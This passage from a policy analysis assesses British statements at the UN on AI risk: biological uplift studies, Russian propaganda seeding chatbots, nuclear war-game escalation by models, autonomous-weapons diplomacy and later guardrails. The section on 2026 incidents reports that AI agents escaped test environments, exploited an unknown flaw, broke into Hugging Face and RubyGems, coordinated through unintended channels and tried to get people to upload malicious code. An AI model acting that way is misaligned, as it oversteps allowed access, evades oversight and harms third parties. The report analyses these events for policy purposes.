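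Laboratory work requires more than answering questions, however. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do it. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

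This is somewhat reassuring about the models that existed when Lammy spoke, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (a large improvement).

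Novices do gain a lot from language models on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models averaged 27.7% on a virology test, against 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, against 31.0%. Experts stayed ahead in molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly double the novices' score, so people left much of the model's knowledge unused, as they did with medical advice.

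Developers' assessments now separate the two dangers. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for help with novel ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

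Specialised design tools have given more reason than chatbots to worry about novel weapons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that software built for drug discovery had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents and apparently new compounds. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a working weapon would still have required skilled chemists. Lammy's fear of weapons that are both novel and accessible was therefore reasonable as a concern about the future. His warning has since become more credible for known agents.

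### Russian propaganda in chatbots

In the General Assembly, Lammy accused Russia of manipulating language models "so that chatbots answer in the voice of their propaganda". There is decent evidence that pro-Russian propagandists are trying to do this. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, said in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

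It is much less clear how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted to spread it. About 33% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim.

Five months later, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a very different result in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually flagging them as unverified or disputed.

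The two audits measured different things. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was known to push, and two-thirds of its prompts were slanted or openly malicious, so its audit was closer to a stress test than to ordinary use. The results also depend on the topic. Alyukov and colleagues argued that chatbots mainly picked up Kremlin-linked sources on obscure subjects where reputable outlets had published little. A chatbot that searches the web will find plenty of accurate reports on a well-covered subject, but a Pravda site may be the only result for a false story about a village that no journalist has visited.

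A later audit supports this explanation. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The rate was around 11% for neutral questions and 24% for malicious ones. These figures are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

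Lammy was right about the attempt, but he made its success sound routine. A person who asks a leading question about an obscure claim runs a real risk of getting propaganda back, but the risk seems fairly low for most questions.

### Miscalculation and escalation

Governments do not publish records of how AI has affected their decisions in a crisis, so researchers rely mainly on war games. In the most recent of the main studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

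Lammy could have drawn on two earlier studies. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly resembled the human teams but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected them. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models play eight countries at once, over 14 turns. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

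These results are alarming, but they are weak evidence of how likely a real war is. No government is known to let a chatbot decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The models faced no real consequences, and they may have been imitating the many novels and strategy texts in which crises get worse. A game that offers many ways to escalate and few ways to negotiate will also tend to produce escalation. Payne's and Rivera's studies had no human players in the same games, so nobody can tell how much of the aggression comes from the models.

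The games also leave out the danger Lammy seems to have had in mind, in which officers stay in charge but rely on faulty or hurried analysis from a machine. Testing that would mean comparing human commanders who receive AI advice under time pressure with commanders who receive no AI advice. His claim that AI creates a risk of escalation is plausible, but there is no good estimate of how large the risk is.

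### The AI Security Institute

Lammy said in both speeches that the institute had "more dedicated researchers than anywhere else in the world". This was probably true among government bodies that test frontier AI. The institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and its American counterpart was much smaller. The European Commission's AI Office had over 125 staff, but they included lawyers and policy specialists, and its main job was regulation.

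"Anywhere else" would also include AI companies, several of which have large safety teams. The companies do not publish comparable headcounts, so the broader claim cannot be checked.

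## How do the speeches fit with British positions and votes at the UN?

Lammy's speeches fit British policy closely, partly because he left out the subjects on which Britain disagrees with the Secretary-General. Britain votes for UN talks on autonomous weapons and military AI, but it has long argued that existing law is enough to govern them, and Lammy mentioned no treaty. In 2026, after AI agents broke out of their test environments, British ministers began to ask for openness from AI companies, quick reporting of incidents, and human control over AI, none of which Lammy had asked for.

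### What others asked for in September 2025

Several speakers in the Council debate made firmer proposals than Lammy did. The table compares the main ones, taken from the United Nations transcript and press summary, with what he said that day and the next.

| Proposal | Speaker | Lammy's response |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control | Guterres | None |
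| Human decision over any use of nuclear weapons | Guterres | None |
| A dedicated UN process on military AI | Guterres | Welcomed the report that recommended it, but took no position on the process |
| Action against malicious use of AI | Bengio | Gave similar warnings about weapons and disinformation |
| Action against loss of control and concentrated power | Bengio | Did not mention loss of control; spoke in the Assembly about unequal gains |
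| Regular briefings to the Council on AI | Slovenia | None |
| Council leadership on rules for AI in war | Poland | None |
| No centralised global governance of AI | United States | No direct reply, but welcomed the UN's new bodies the next day |
| International consensus on AI governance | China | Called in general terms for states to act together |

Bengio also wanted two things that Lammy did not mention: international "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no state would allow, and research into verification. States that distrust each other will not keep to an agreement unless they can check that the others are doing so. Bengio said researchers were working on software and hardware for such checks.

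These omissions may not mean much, because Lammy spoke for only a few minutes, probably from a text written before he heard the other speakers. But Guterres had been calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2023, so the British delegation must have expected him to raise it.

Britain could fairly easily have supported Slovenia's request. Woodward had told the Council in 2024 that it "must remain ahead of emerging threats", and regular briefings would help it do that with little effort. The Council has since discussed technology several times without such an arrangement, but only because individual presidents chose the subject.

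### Autonomous weapons

Britain and Guterres disagree more about the treaty than about the weapons. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence said it opposed AI-enabled weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". These seem close to the systems Guterres wants to ban. But Britain has argued that the law of war already covers them, and in 2023 it joined the United States and several other allies in proposing draft articles that built on existing law.

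Britain's votes are consistent with this. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, and Britain voted in favour. It also supported the follow-up resolution in late 2025, although the United States had by then switched to voting against. Both votes were for more talks, which a government could support while opposing a treaty.

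The main talks take place in Geneva, in the expert group that Russia did not want the Council to pre-empt. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Two weeks after Lammy's speeches, Britain's disarmament ambassador, Riley (2025), welcomed the group's progress towards "a possible future instrument" in *Statement by the United Kingdom*. This was careful wording, since an "instrument" could be either a treaty or a political declaration that binds nobody.

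Britain argues that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful to use in a town, with or without AI. Before deploying any new weapon, states that have joined the relevant treaty must also check that it can be used lawfully. A ban would have to define autonomy, and engineers might soon make that definition obsolete. The states with the most powerful militaries might also refuse to sign.

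Britain's own record provides the strongest argument against relying on existing law alone. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal when governments banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Britain joined both treaties. Those bans replaced a judgement about each attack with a simple rule. The same argument applies to autonomous weapons, because existing law does not specify how much human control is enough, and each state decides for itself, often in secret.

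A defender of the British position could point out that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Their absence is a real weakness, but both treaties still led many other countries to destroy their stockpiles. The reply seems to me stronger than the claim that existing law is sufficient, but weaker as an answer to the worry about who would sign.

The group was due to finish its work in time for a review conference in November 2026. On 24 November, Guterres was still urging states to start negotiating a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). By then, his 2026 deadline was practically out of reach.

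### Military AI and nuclear command

Military AI is a broader subject than autonomous weapons, and Britain has been more willing to support UN work on it. In December 2024 Britain voted for the resolution, passed by 159 votes to 2, that led to the report Lammy welcomed. A year later it also supported the Assembly's decision to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva. Britain therefore backed at least a modest version of the process that Lammy had not discussed.

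Britain has also worked hard on voluntary agreements outside the UN, including through the summits on responsible military AI. The usual argument for these agreements is that governments will adopt sensible practices sooner if they do not have to sign a treaty. The February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, gave that argument little support, as only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its principles. Britain endorsed them, but the United States and China did not. If the biggest military powers stay out of voluntary agreements too, their absence from a treaty is a weaker reason to avoid one.

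Lammy could have agreed with Guterres on nuclear weapons without changing British policy. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That commitment covers more than the final order to launch, because leaders also depend on warning systems for information.

Britain has been less willing to let the Assembly take up the matter. In late 2025 more than a hundred states voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but Britain, France, Russia and the United States did not support it. Nuclear powers generally resist outside scrutiny of their command systems because an enemy could exploit the details. But other countries would also suffer from a nuclear war started by mistake, and at present they have to take these promises on trust.

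### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, so there is no British vote to compare with Lammy's praise for them. When it approved the Panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

At the 2025 debate, the American representative said his government rejected all efforts "to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations. Britain could welcome the new bodies without directly challenging that position, because neither can compel anyone. In September 2026 the Panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The brief was useful because governments without their own testing institute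 could read the same account as Britain or the United States.

### How the government used Lammy's speeches

Officials cited Lammy at least twice in the following months, both times for fairly general remarks. When Riley called for a stronger defence of arms control, he referred to Lammy's Assembly speech but left out what Lammy had said about AI.

The other occasion was a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 about a moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister, replied for the government. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records her saying that Lammy had set out Britain's commitment to using AI "responsibly, safely, legally and ethically". She offered this as an example of international cooperation, but Lammy's sentence was about how Britain would use AI, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

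Lloyd did not mention the moratorium in her reply. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control. It also supported a £15 million fund for research on preventing misalignment. The government was therefore paying attention to loss of control, even though Lammy did not mention it in the Council.

She also said that Britain's ambition to lead in developing AI would "keep us safest of all", because it matters who builds the models and infrastructure. This is a serious argument against one country stopping alone, since it would lose its influence over those that continue. It is much weaker against an international moratorium, under which everyone would stop. And if competition is pushing companies to take risks, another strong competitor could make things worse.

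### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

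In September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about the AI Security Institute's own incident along with the companies' cases (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He explained that people had given the agents tasks and left them to work for hours or days with little supervision. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated through a channel nobody had meant them to have. Some tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

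Narayan also gave reasons not to exaggerate the incidents. All of them took place in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some agents had impossible tasks, and some reached the real internet but still treated it as a simulation. He said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

According to Narayan, the organisations that the agents affected had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards, which complicates Lammy's claim that resilience was the "only one way forward". Good ordinary defences had not been enough, so the developers also needed to contain their agents. The government still supported resilience, and later that month Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reported Narayan urging other countries to strengthen theirs.

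### Miliband in the Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, almost exactly a year after Lammy's speech, France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio, now co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told members that the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He said that "the race is not a law of nature", rejecting the companies' argument that competition left them no choice.

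The company leaders asked for more than Lammy did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and fast systems for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways for states to verify commitments, and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions, and warned against frightening, science-fiction accounts of AI.

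Ed Miliband, Foreign Secretary in Burnham's government, spoke for Britain. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, Shang and Tan (2026) paraphrase him as saying that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must prepare better for accidents. He added that people would get the full benefits of AI only with proper regulation. The Chinese word for regulation can also mean supervision, so he may not have been promising new laws.

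Even so, Miliband went further than Lammy, who had not asked anything of AI companies. Miliband wanted governments to make them more open. He also treated regulation as a condition for enjoying AI's benefits, which Lammy had mostly discussed separately from safeguards.

The United States still opposed anything resembling global control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Russia agreed that people must control AI but wanted each state to decide how. These positions leave room for states to exchange information about incidents, but little room for the Council to set rules.

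British ministers continued to raise technology at the UN. In October, Chris Elmore, a junior Foreign Office minister, called for "rigorous testing and assurance" at a Council meeting on emerging technologies at sea, according to Newsroom America's *UK Sets Out Three Priorities for Emerging Technologies in Maritime Security* (2026). That is closer to the call for safety testing that summaries sometimes attribute to Lammy, although Elmore was talking about maritime security.

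### Burnham's proposals

Burnham addressed the General Assembly the evening before Miliband spoke. According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), he said that decisions about AI "must be taken by elected governments". He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek one set of global principles and standards. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

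Like Lammy, Burnham praised AI's uses in medicine and accused Russia of manipulating information. He also announced a defence partnership with the United States, while Lammy had announced nothing comparable. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the two defence ministries will work together on AI and autonomy to protect infrastructure and deliver new military technology faster.

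On 30 November Burnham set out four guardrails to a committee of senior MPs. As the Prime Minister's Office lists them:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

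These rest on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The first guardrail suggests that control means people can monitor a system and stop it. It cannot sensibly mean that a person must approve every step, because agents are useful largely for the work they do unsupervised. Being able to monitor and stop a system is still a demanding standard, given that the OpenAI agents carried on for days in July.

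The second and third guardrails are the most concrete, and they overlap with what Altman and Amodei had asked for in the Council. The fourth is more an aim than a rule. Burnham asked companies to cooperate and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing, but he did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

He hopes that G20 members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city that will host their summit. The G20 is a reasonable choice because it includes the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, and is small enough for leaders to bargain directly. But most UN members have no seat of their own in the G20, and it works by consensus, so American opposition could be as much of an obstacle there as it is at the UN.

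### What changed after Lammy

Much of the British approach stayed the same. Like Lammy and Cleverly before him, Burnham presented AI as both an opportunity and a danger, and like Cleverly he sought agreement outside the Security Council. The AI Security Institute remained central, but Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, which Lammy had not done.

The clearest change is the greater emphasis on human control. Lammy described superintelligence as acting "on our behalf", while Burnham warned of AI that could improve itself in ways people might not understand or be able to control. Burnham was partly returning to an older British theme, since Dowden had raised loss of control in the Assembly in 2023. The principle Burnham set out in November was about advanced AI in general, and he did not apply it to autonomous weapons or endorse the treaty Guterres wants.

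No public evidence shows that Lammy's speeches caused any of these changes. Ministers gave other reasons, chiefly the incidents and the speed of AI progress. Burnham also cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had made possible. The change in tone began before he took office. In early July Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting and called for global rules (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*).
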